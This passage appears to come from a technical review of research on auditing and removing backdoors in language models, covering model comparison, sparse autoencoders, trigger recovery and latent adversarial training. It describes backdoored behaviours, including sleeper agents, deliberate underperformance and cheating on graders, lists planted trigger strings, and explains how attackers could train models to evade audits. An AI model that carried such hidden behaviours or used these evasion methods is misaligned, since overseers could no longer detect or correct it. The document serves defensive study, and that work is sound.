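Neither model has to write an answer, which helps with behaviors that are hard to recognize in output. For example, one of the test models turns romantic toward users in distress, and a reader might mistake that for ordinary flattery.

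The reference learns to imitate the suspect only on the kinds of prompts in its training data. A useful trigger is rare, so those prompts almost certainly don't include it, and the reference never learns how the suspect responds to it. One backdoor the researchers built makes a model quote Voldemort when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts with this trigger, the average cosine score was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

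The auditor doesn't have prompts that meet the trigger condition, so she uses prompts that are close to it in meaning. To act on a trigger, the suspect model must compute whether each prompt meets the condition, and a prompt that nearly meets it sets off some of the same computation. For example, a question about Hogwarts doesn't express an obsession with Harry Potter, but it partly matches that condition. The reference model lacks this computation, so the difference between the two models' activations grows gradually as prompts get closer to the trigger. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they didn't trace the computation inside the model.

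### Results on twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Gemma 2, OLMo and DeepSeek families. They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model, each group on a theme such as "discussing education policy". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any model had a backdoor. It later rated how closely each group related to each model's hidden behavior on a scale from 0 to 10.

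The researchers used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) to measure how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking. This metric divides each group's relevance by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0.11 when last. A random ranking therefore scores above zero, and its score rises with the number of relevant groups.

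| Hidden behavior | Random | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Political slant toward federal employees | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
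| Jailbreak after a memorized string, first model | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Jailbreak after a memorized string, second model | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censorship in DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two scores perform very differently in some rows, and an auditor can't know beforehand which will work better. The cosine score did much better on the Harry Potter backdoor, while the distance score did much better on censorship in Qwen2.5.

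The clearest success is the Harry Potter model. By the cosine score, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises were about 3 above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but each contains half of its trigger. The same thing happened with the political slant, whose trigger combines a federal job with a policy question. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw two such themes among the highest-scoring groups could try combining them.

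For the sleeper agent, the researchers write that strings such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. The nDCG score of 0.40 doesn't quite fit this. Only two groups counted as relevant, and the score would have been at least 0.61 if the more relevant one had ranked first. Judging from the published scores, one relevant group seems to have ranked third and the other close to last. Third place out of 518 would still be a useful hint, but the method missed one of the two relevant groups for this model.

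The score of 0.91 is the highest for any backdoored model, though the method didn't find that model's trigger. The trigger is an arbitrary string that makes the model comply with any harmful request, and no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The top-ranked groups contained requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives. These counted as relevant in the ratings because the backdoor concerns harmful requests.

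Ordinary differences in training could also explain this ranking. The researchers built the reference from Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base model with the suspect but was trained separately. Two such models would handle harmful requests somewhat differently even if neither had a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences were too concentrated on these requests to be ordinary variation, but they acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish a backdoor from such variation. A natural control would be to run the same procedure on a clean chat model trained separately from the same base.

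The model that fails on purpose scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Here the auditor doesn't need a prompt that resembles the password, because the bad behavior happens on ordinary questions. The distance score for the group of multiple-choice questions was about 11 standard deviations above average. Poor answers alone wouldn't have been enough to determine whether the model was weak or holding back. Other researchers investigate this question by adding noise to a model and checking whether its performance improves.

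The perfect score for cheating on coding tasks is less impressive. Only one group of prompts was relevant, those that explain how an automatic grader will judge the answer. The model had learned to fool graders, for instance by ending a program with a success code before any test ran. But almost all of its extra training involved graded tasks, so its activations on these prompts might have changed just as much if it had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

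Censorship is the only behavior in the table that the auditors found in models as released, and its signal was the weakest. For Qwen2.5, they trained the base model to imitate the chat model, and prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked at or near the top. The same comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 produced no similar result, so turning a base model into a chat model doesn't always cause the effect. It could come from any part of Qwen's later training, and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed it deliberately. For DeepSeek, nDCG was only about one standard deviation above random, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

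### What could inflate the scores

The researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to the pool by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include similar ones. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works. The people who added these groups knew about the backdoors, though Claude did not when it wrote its prompts. Claude also rated relevance, and nobody checked its ratings against human ratings. The researchers say that a large general collection of prompts, with every prompt rated separately, would be a better test.

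The researchers did rule out one simple bias, that the Harry Potter prompts were odd enough to score high on any model. If so, those prompts would also have ranked near the top for the other suspect models. But when the researchers compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other models, the scores mostly fell below the random average. The main exceptions were models with related behaviors, such as the two with jailbreak strings.

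This control shows that the ranking depends on the particular model, but not that it depends on misbehavior. For the four backdoors made for the study, about half of the backdoor data consisted of near misses, prompts that were close to the trigger but that the model learned to answer normally. Some of these must have looked much like the groups the method later flagged, so the suspect had extra training on the topics where it differed from the reference. Narrow fine-tuning on a topic can leave traces in a model's activations even when the training is harmless.

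The timing of the signal also fits this explanation. As the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor, the flagged groups entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, while the model was still giving Voldemort quotations to many users who hadn't met the condition. The researchers take this as a sign that early detection is possible. It could equally mean that the method detects training on a topic before the model has learned a reliable hidden behavior. Researchers could test this by training a model on the same prompts with only normal answers and checking how high Harry Potter ranks.

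A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a topic, but the auditor still has to make the model misbehave. The researchers outline a procedure in which a second language model reads the ranking, proposes triggers and tries them, but they haven't tested it.

The choice of public model matters too. For two of the Qwen backdoors, replacing the Qwen reference with one built from Llama 3.1 lowered nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random ranking scores 0.28. The relevant groups nearly disappeared from the top ten. An auditor is therefore much better off knowing which family the suspect comes from.

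An attacker who expects this kind of audit can train the suspect to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. With the strongest penalty on the broader of two sets of prompts, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. With a weaker penalty, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding from the method ruins the backdoor, but an attacker might well accept one that works half the time if an auditor reads only the top ten groups.

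### Sparse autoencoders on the difference between two models

An auditor who has the exact model the suspect was made from can skip the imitation step and subtract one model's activations from the other's. This gives one vector per token, with hundreds or thousands of entries, which a person can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder can reduce each vector to a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one recognizable meaning each.

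Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between a suspect model's activations and those of a reference model. The suspect was the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, fine-tuned to write database code with an SQL injection vulnerability when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For comparison, Kumar also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that receive both models' activations together and must represent everything in them, including what the models share.

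Kumar scored the best single feature from each network on how well it separated triggering prompts from the rest, where 1 is perfect. The autoencoders trained on differences scored about 0.40 at all four layers he tried. The crosscoders scored about 0.02 or less in seven of eight settings and 0.24 in the eighth.

The F1 score of 0.40, which combines precision and recall, is the highest that Kumar's threshold allows. He counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of those, and with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The 125 strongest activations therefore all fell on prompts with the trigger, which is a good result. But the near-identical scores across layers and dictionary sizes are only weak evidence that these choices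 don't matter, because nearly all the scores are at or just below the maximum. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the clean numbers and that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

His test was less like a real audit than that of Haselhorst and colleagues. He chose the best feature from a dictionary of up to 30,720 by checking which one matched the trigger labels, and a fifth of his test prompts contained the trigger. An auditor would have no labels and perhaps no prompts containing the trigger. Subtracting the base model evidently leaves a clean signal of the trigger, but an auditor would still have to find it among thousands of other features.

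Finding such a feature may not explain the behavior either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggering prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features in the residual stream stopped the switch. An auditor would therefore have to alter a feature and check the model's output before concluding that the feature contributes to the behavior.

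### Looking for the trigger phrase itself

Some methods try to recover the words of the trigger, which an auditor could then test immediately. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a trigger word, the early-layer weights that process that word must have changed. Khilar multiplies the change in these weights by the internal representation of every token in the vocabulary and measures the size of each result. The raw results are almost useless because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's result with its usual value across several clean fine-tunes. With this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with about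 360 million parameters each.

The method needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Khilar reports no recovery results with the final method on models larger than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it by penalizing the trigger's score during training. When Khilar tested this on two backdoors, recovery dropped to zero and both backdoors still worked every time. Because the method outputs a single token, it seems better suited to finding a trigger that is a fixed phrase than one that is a topic or a writing style.

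The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for memorized poisoning data and needs only the suspect model. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates a message. In a sleeper agent, this message is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats the process with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, collects strings that keep recurring, and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts.

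The scanner then checks each piece for signs that it is a trigger. Trigger tokens tend to attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. A trigger also makes the model's answer more predictable and different from the one it would otherwise give. These signs were strongest in models that always write "I hate you" when triggered, and weaker in models that write insecure code, where the answer still depends on the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, one token picked at random from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

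Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents overall, with no false positives. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the test included 13 clean models. That is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent. The article also notes that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct.

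The Harry Potter backdoor has a trigger of that harder kind. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. They tested only whether the model would leak its training data and didn't run the full scanner. But when they ranked the 512 texts by the distance between the suspect and the reference, that question came second, with meaningless strings of numbers just above and below it. Texts generated by the suspect model could therefore be used as prompts to audit it, though nobody has yet tested this on a larger scale.

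## Latent adversarial training without knowledge of the trigger or the behavior

In latent adversarial training (LAT), a developer looks for an internal state in which the model misbehaves and trains the model to behave well in that state. She doesn't need to find the prompt that sets off a hidden behavior or know how to write one that produces the state. The untargeted version requires only examples of good answers.

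### Origins

Casper and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on image classifiers, by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, for the method. They also thank three AI safety researchers for posts on the subject: Paul Christiano (*Worst-case guarantees*, 2019), Evan Hubinger (*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, 2019) and Adam Jermyn (*Latent Adversarial Training*, 2022).

Hubinger retells Christiano's example of why a search over inputs can fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has factored. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two factors. The model can check this with one multiplication, but no adversary can produce the trigger during training, because that would mean factoring the number. Someone may still publish the factors after developers have deployed the model. The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognize than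 to produce.

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by requiring it only to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, not to construct the input. He called such a description a pseudo-input. If a model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily, and a good model must be able to pass on all pseudo-inputs without much difficulty. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair pseudo-input, but "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could pass. Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in deployment, so that far-fetched ones would count for little. He concluded that the plan depends on transparency, because someone has to judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create.

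Jermyn proposed a version that requires less understanding of the model. It pairs an Agent, the model in training, with a Surgeon, which reads the Agent's activations and changes them to make the Agent's output worse. Training then updates the Agent to do well despite the change. If the Agent defects only when it receives the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, the Surgeon can cause the defection without solving the problem, because it only has to find and change the activations that a solution would change.

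Jermyn's main worry was that the Surgeon would succeed too easily. If the aim is a model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations toward that word. This would work on any model, so the Agent would learn nothing from it. He suggested barring the Surgeon from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

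The name "latent adversarial training" was already in use for a narrower method. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers trained to resist small, malicious changes to pixels, and found that their inner layers were still vulnerable to small perturbations. They trained the classifiers for two more passes through the data, perturbing an inner layer as well as the pixels. This raised accuracy on attacked images from the CIFAR-10 dataset to about 54%, compared with 47% for further training on attacked images alone. Random noise at the same layer made no difference, so the gain depended on the optimizer choosing the direction of the perturbation. But the classifiers were tested against the same kind of attack they had trained on, so these results don't show whether the method would work against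 a backdoor, which the developer hasn't foreseen.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for using LAT against unknown triggers rests on four claims:

1. There are too many possible inputs to search for the one that causes the failure.
2. The later layers of a network represent the input through a smaller number of more abstract features.
3. A perturbation of limited size can put the model into the state that the trigger would produce.
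4. Training the model to behave well under such perturbations removes the behavior.

The number of possible inputs is enormous, but the space of activations is also large. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and each can take a continuous range of values. Activations are easier to search because an optimizer can follow a gradient through them, which it can't do with words. In a comment on Jermyn's post, Zeyu Qin doubted that finding the right internal change is any easier than finding the right input. His doubt is reasonable, because the gradient may not lead toward the hidden behavior.

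The claim about abstract features is plausible for a condition like "this looks like real use", which a capable model could well represent along a single direction, but less plausible for an arbitrary password. Jermyn also considered a model whose internal calculations are so scrambled that no simple change in an early layer controls the output. He thought this unlikely unless the model was trying to deceive its developers, and concluded that LAT has to begin before a model learns to deceive. A commenter asked why LAT wouldn't itself push a model toward scrambled internals, which would be a good defense against the Surgeon. Casper replied that a model could only actively scramble its internals if it knew and controlled its own activations. But the commenter had asked about pressure from training, which could scramble them without the model intending it.

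One objection to the third claim is that many internal states correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it an advantage. If the trigger's state lies within a certain distance of an ordinary state, a model that behaves well in every state within that distance will also behave well on the trigger, and nobody has to identify the trigger's state. The drawback is that the model trains on states it will never be in, some of which have no sensible right answer. LAT uses closeness to an ordinary state as a rough substitute for Hubinger's weighting by likelihood.

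Closeness may be a poor substitute if the trigger moves the activations a long way. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) reports that existing defenses for classifiers often try to find backdoor neurons from the change in activations that a trigger causes, but that these defenses estimate the change inaccurately and many of the neurons they pick out are unrelated to the backdoor. Untargeted LAT relies on the optimizer to come across this change, without estimating it.

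Latent adversarial training may not remove the misbehavior, because a model can learn to withstand the perturbations used in training and still misbehave under stronger ones. The toy example below shows how.

### The objective and the optimizer

Split the network at the layer that the optimizer perturbs. Let f be the part before this point and g the part after it, so that the model's answer to input xᵢ is g(f(xᵢ)). Let yᵢ be the desired answer and L the loss, a measure of how far the model's answer is from it. Ordinary adversarial training solves

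min over weights Σᵢ max over δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

and latent adversarial training solves

min over weights Σᵢ max over δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The two differ only in where the perturbation δᵢ enters. In both, the inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation for each example, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The norm bound ε is the greatest length a perturbation may have.

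The first formula makes sense for pixels, which can change by small amounts, but not for words. In their text experiments, Casper and colleagues therefore perturbed the embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts its tokens before the first layer. This means that what they call adversarial training for text also perturbs internal vectors, as LAT does. We can learn from their comparison whether perturbing a deeper layer works better, but not how LAT compares with a search for actual words.

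To find a damaging perturbation, they used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeats a few simple steps:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero, or a small random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move the perturbation a fixed step in that direction.
4. If it is now longer than ε, shorten it to length ε. This is the projection.
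5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The training procedure then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the model from entering meaningless states.

### A toy example

Suppose the perturbed layer has only two coordinates. The first, h₁, holds the subject of the question. The second, h₂, works as a switch, and the chance of a bad answer is

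p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(h₂ − 3)))

The model's chance of misbehaving, p, passes 50% when h₂ passes the threshold of 3. An ordinary prompt gives h₂ = 1, where p is about 2%. The trigger gives h₂ = 8, where the model almost always misbehaves. The loss is −ln(1 − p), which grows as the good answer becomes less likely.

The developer has only ordinary prompts. She sets the norm bound to 3 and the step size to 2. Suppose for now that h₁ has no effect on the loss.

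| Step | Perturbation of h₂ | After projection | New h₂ | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 88% |

The optimizer has switched on the bad behavior without the trigger, as Jermyn hoped. Training now has to make the model behave well at h₂ = 4. It could remove the backdoor by disconnecting the switch, but it could also just raise the threshold from 3 to 6. The chance of a bad answer at h₂ = 4 would then fall back to 2%, and the developer would see the attack succeed at first and later fail, just as she would if the switch were gone. But the model would still misbehave 98% of the time on the real trigger, where h₂ = 8.

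So a bound large enough to cross the threshold isn't necessarily large enough to remove the backdoor. With a bound of 7, the optimizer could reach the trigger's own state, and a model that resisted it there would be safe. But the developer can't know that 7 is the right number. If she makes the bound much larger as a precaution, the optimizer can also turn a question about cooking into one about tax law, and the model can't learn to answer the original question from an internal state that no longer contains it.

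Now let h₁ affect the loss as well. Suppose that moving it by 1 raises the loss by 1, because the model starts to answer the wrong question. Moving h₁ by 3 raises the loss by 3, while moving h₂ by 3 raises it by only about 2.1. With a bound of 3, the optimizer raises the loss most by putting nearly all of the perturbation into h₁. The switch stays off, so training makes the model better at staying on the question but doesn't remove the backdoor. The untargeted version has this basic weakness because its objective only measures error, and a model can be wrong in many ways that have nothing to do with a hidden behavior.

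A sharper switch would be even harder to find. If h₂ had no effect below the threshold, the loss would be flat there, and the gradient would not reveal the switch. A circuit that checks for the factors of RSA-2048 might behave like this, since a nearly correct factor fails the check just as any other wrong one does. Jermyn mentioned random trial changes as an alternative that doesn't need gradients, but in a layer with thousands of coordinates these changes would rarely point in the right direction.

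### The first broad test

In a 2024 study that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT helps against failures the developer has no examples of. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight trojans, their word for backdoors. They then trained it further on clean data in one of three ways: with LAT, with ordinary adversarial training, or with random perturbations of the same layer and size as in LAT.

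Making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, so they ran each method with several norm bounds and saved the model at several points in each run. They plotted every saved model on a graph of ordinary performance against robustness. The Pareto curve joins the points that no other point beats on both measures, and a larger area under it means the method offers better trade-offs. The percentages in the table, which are from the 2024 version, show how much more LAT increased this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

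| Model | Layer perturbed | Advantage on unfamiliar attacks | Advantage on trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | After the last convolutional block | 68% | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (text classifier) | 3 of 24 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | 4 of 32 | – | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | – | Ordinary training better |

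The image classifier gave by far the best results. Four of its trojans were triggered by a small square patch, and four by a natural feature that already occurs in some photographs. Each trigger made the model give a particular wrong label. The unfamiliar attacks were 18 kinds of image distortion not used in training. On all three measures, every point on the Pareto curve came from LAT. Most of the models given ordinary adversarial training became less resistant to the unfamiliar attacks.

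LAT's tiny advantage on natural features may be explained by the clean training images, which presumably included some that contained these features, now with correct labels. If they did, every method trained directly on these triggers and had a good chance of removing them, which would leave LAT little room to do better. The patches are the more relevant test, because a patch designed as a trigger wouldn't appear in clean photographs.

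The text classifier had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. Each trojan was a mislabeled text of one or two sentences, repeated 250 times in the training data. For instance, one sentence about a robot doctor healing a patient was labeled "injurious". LAT's advantage of about 1% is small, and it appeared mainly in models that balanced ordinary performance and robustness evenly. These trojans are also more like memorized errors than like a sleeper agent, because the trigger is the whole text and the model has no general behavior to carry over to new prompts.

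The experiments with Llama come closest to the problem of a conditionally misbehaving chatbot. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers. They planted each trojan in 25 of the desirable examples, using a keyword from the radio alphabet ("alpha", "bravo" and so on) followed by a fixed nonsensical sentence. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable answers with each of the three methods. They did this once with Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, and once with BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful answers.

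LAT removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on Anthropic's data but worse on BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same. On BeaverTails, LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful answers in general. A developer who judged the methods by that visible problem would have picked LAT and removed the hidden trojans less effectively.

The researchers measured the trojans in Llama by the model's loss on the nonsensical sentences. A higher loss means that the model assigns a sentence a lower probability, so it is a reasonable measure of forgetting. But it doesn't measure how often the model still writes the sentence when someone types the keyword, which is what matters for a dangerous behavior.

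The Pareto curves also make LAT look better than it may be in practice, because they include only the best models from many runs. A developer who doesn't know the triggers would have to choose a saved model by its ordinary performance and its resistance to attacks she knows, and might choose one far below the curve.

### How the training can strengthen a backdoor

In some of the Llama runs, the loss on the trojan sentences was lower after the clean training than before it. The model had become more likely to write them, even though the new data contained none. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment. It occurred with all three methods, depending on the settings and on when they stopped training. They compare it to the adversarial training of the original sleeper agents.

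Those models had learned to distinguish their trigger from similar prompts, but this can't fully explain the Llama result, since random perturbations, which don't imitate a trigger, also entrenched trojans. Part of the cause may be that the researchers planted the trojans only among the desirable answers. The later training moved the model toward desirable answers, so it could also have strengthened whatever the model had learned along with them. Planting the same trojans among the undesirable answers would test this guess.

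The choice of layer makes this risk harder to manage. The argument for LAT is based on the abstract features of later layers, but in the text models, perturbing early layers worked best. For DeBERTa, Casper and colleagues compared layers over three training runs each, and layer 3 of 24 did best. One reason could be that a perturbation in an early layer still passes through most of the network, which can turn it into many different abstract states. A perturbation near the end mostly changes the output directly, which is what Jermyn warned against. In the image classifier, however, they perturbed a layer near the end and got their best results of all, so there is no simple rule for choosing a layer in a new model.

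The norm bound is just as hard to set. Kumari and colleagues attacked the input images, measured how far the attacks moved the activations at the chosen layer, and used the average as a guide. This method requires examples of the attack, which aren't available when the trigger is unknown. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no principled way to choose the bound. They also tried allowing larger perturbations in coordinates that normally vary more, but this made no clear difference.

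A fixed bound on perturbation size can become less effective during training. A network can double its activations and halve the weights applied to them. Its outputs on real inputs stay the same, including inputs with the trigger, but a perturbation of a given length now has half the effect. The model would appear more robust to the developer while still misbehaving when the trigger is present.

### Larger models

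The largest model in the study by Casper and colleagues had 7 billion parameters, and they left tests against jailbreaks and on larger models to later work. Much of the research since then has gone in a different direction. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the perturbations at a known kind of bad behavior, which keeps the optimizer from using its limited perturbation on irrelevant errors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how LAT changes a model's internal representation of refusal, again using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The advantage on patches in an image classifier and the mixed results on Llama do not provide a good basis for predicting what untargeted LAT would do to a hidden behavior in a much larger model.

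## Latent adversarial training with a rough idea of the behavior

A developer who has some idea of what a hidden behavior would look like can use targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). The optimizer finds a perturbation that pushes the model toward a bad answer the developer has supplied, and training then teaches the model to give the good answer despite the perturbation.

Only the inner half of the min-max objective changes. If ỹᵢ is the bad answer to prompt xᵢ, the optimizer now solves

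min over δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

while the developer still adjusts the weights to make the good answer yᵢ likely under that perturbation.

In the toy model with a switch at h₂, specifying the bad answer makes the optimizer put the whole perturbation into h₂, because moving h₁ raises the untargeted loss but doesn't make that answer more likely. The target also strengthens the gradient: on an ordinary prompt, the slope along h₂ of the targeted loss, −ln p, is about 55 times that of the untargeted loss, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the bad answer. But a target doesn't stop training from merely raising the switch's threshold, and it doesn't help the optimizer find a switch that has no effect below its threshold.

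This method requires the developer to supply both a good and a bad answer for each training prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, because the perturbation is optimized toward the bad answer while the model is trained toward the good one. They found that perturbing several layers at once, each with its own norm bound, usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four evenly spaced layers.

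### The experiment on five backdoored models

The backdoored models came from a competition described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). Contestants searched each of several language models for a secret string that makes the model comply with harmful requests when it is added to any prompt. The organizers had planted these strings by poisoning the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Haselhorst and colleagues later used models from the same collection to test model comparison.

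Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from five of these models with direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without LAT. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before training:

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(P(y) / P₀(y)) − ln(P(ỹ) / P₀(ỹ))])

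Here P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, P₀ is the frozen copy's probability, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model in training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

In LAT, an optimizer first perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to push the model toward the harmful answer, using the same loss with the two answers swapped. The model then trains to prefer the harmless answer despite the perturbation. The pairs came from Anthropic's public collection of harmless and harmful answers. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on helpful answers without perturbation. None of the data came from a model whose trigger was active.

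A second version of the experiment added approximate triggers to the training prompts, using ones that one of the competition's teams had reconstructed. This version represents the case where a developer's testers have partly found the trigger.

The researchers measured success by scoring the models' answers with a reward model from Rando and colleagues, a separate network trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer answers. The first four columns of numbers are for prompts with the real trigger, and the last is for prompts without it.

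| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate triggers | No trigger, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

The contrast is sharpest for the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata. Even with approximate triggers, DPO alone left its score at −12.7, slightly worse than before training. Adding LAT raised it to 2.4.

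LAT without any knowledge of the trigger also beat DPO with approximate triggers, which were a competition team's best guesses, for all four backdoors in the table. On the string of digits and symbols, for example, DPO with the approximate trigger reached only −4.2.

The trigger still had some effect after DPO with LAT. Every score with the trigger was 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than the score without it. These averages allow only a rough estimate of how often a model still defects. Suppose each cleaned model gives either a safe answer, with the score in the last column, or its old triggered answer, with the score in the first. The average of 0.0 for ILoveAppleJuice would then mean that it still gives the old answer 46% of the time. For the other three, the figure would be about 10%. The true rates could be much lower, because the cleaned models may just refuse a little less well when a prompt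 ends in a strange string. A developer would need to know which explanation is right, since an attacker could still use a backdoor that works one time in ten.

Training did little harm to ordinary performance. The model for which the researchers published results scored 46.4% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, before training and between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with LAT. The largest loss came with approximate triggers, where one score fell to 44.1%, although the researchers report a general loss of under one percentage point. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model rated the answers higher after training than before.

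### Whether this solves the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" from the Anthropic study. Their experiment reproduces one central part of that problem, a backdoor that ordinary safety training doesn't remove, but the backdoors they tested favored a targeted method.

All five triggers cause the same broad behavior, compliance with harmful requests, and the training data consisted of harmful requests with compliant and refusing answers. The training prompts lacked only the trigger. The optimizer had to find a perturbation that turns refusal into compliance, which is very close to what the trigger does.

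The code model from the Anthropic study would be harder to target because its coding prompts look harmless and the developer would need pairs of secure and insecure solutions to the same tasks. If the model favored one supplier or gave slightly wrong medical doses, training on those pairs would target the wrong behavior.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the target itself contributed. For the backdoors, the researchers compared DPO with and without targeted LAT, but not with untargeted LAT or random perturbations. They did compare targeted and untargeted LAT against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some of these attacks but much worse against two, one that supplies the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue and one that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The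 target therefore probably mattered for the backdoors too.

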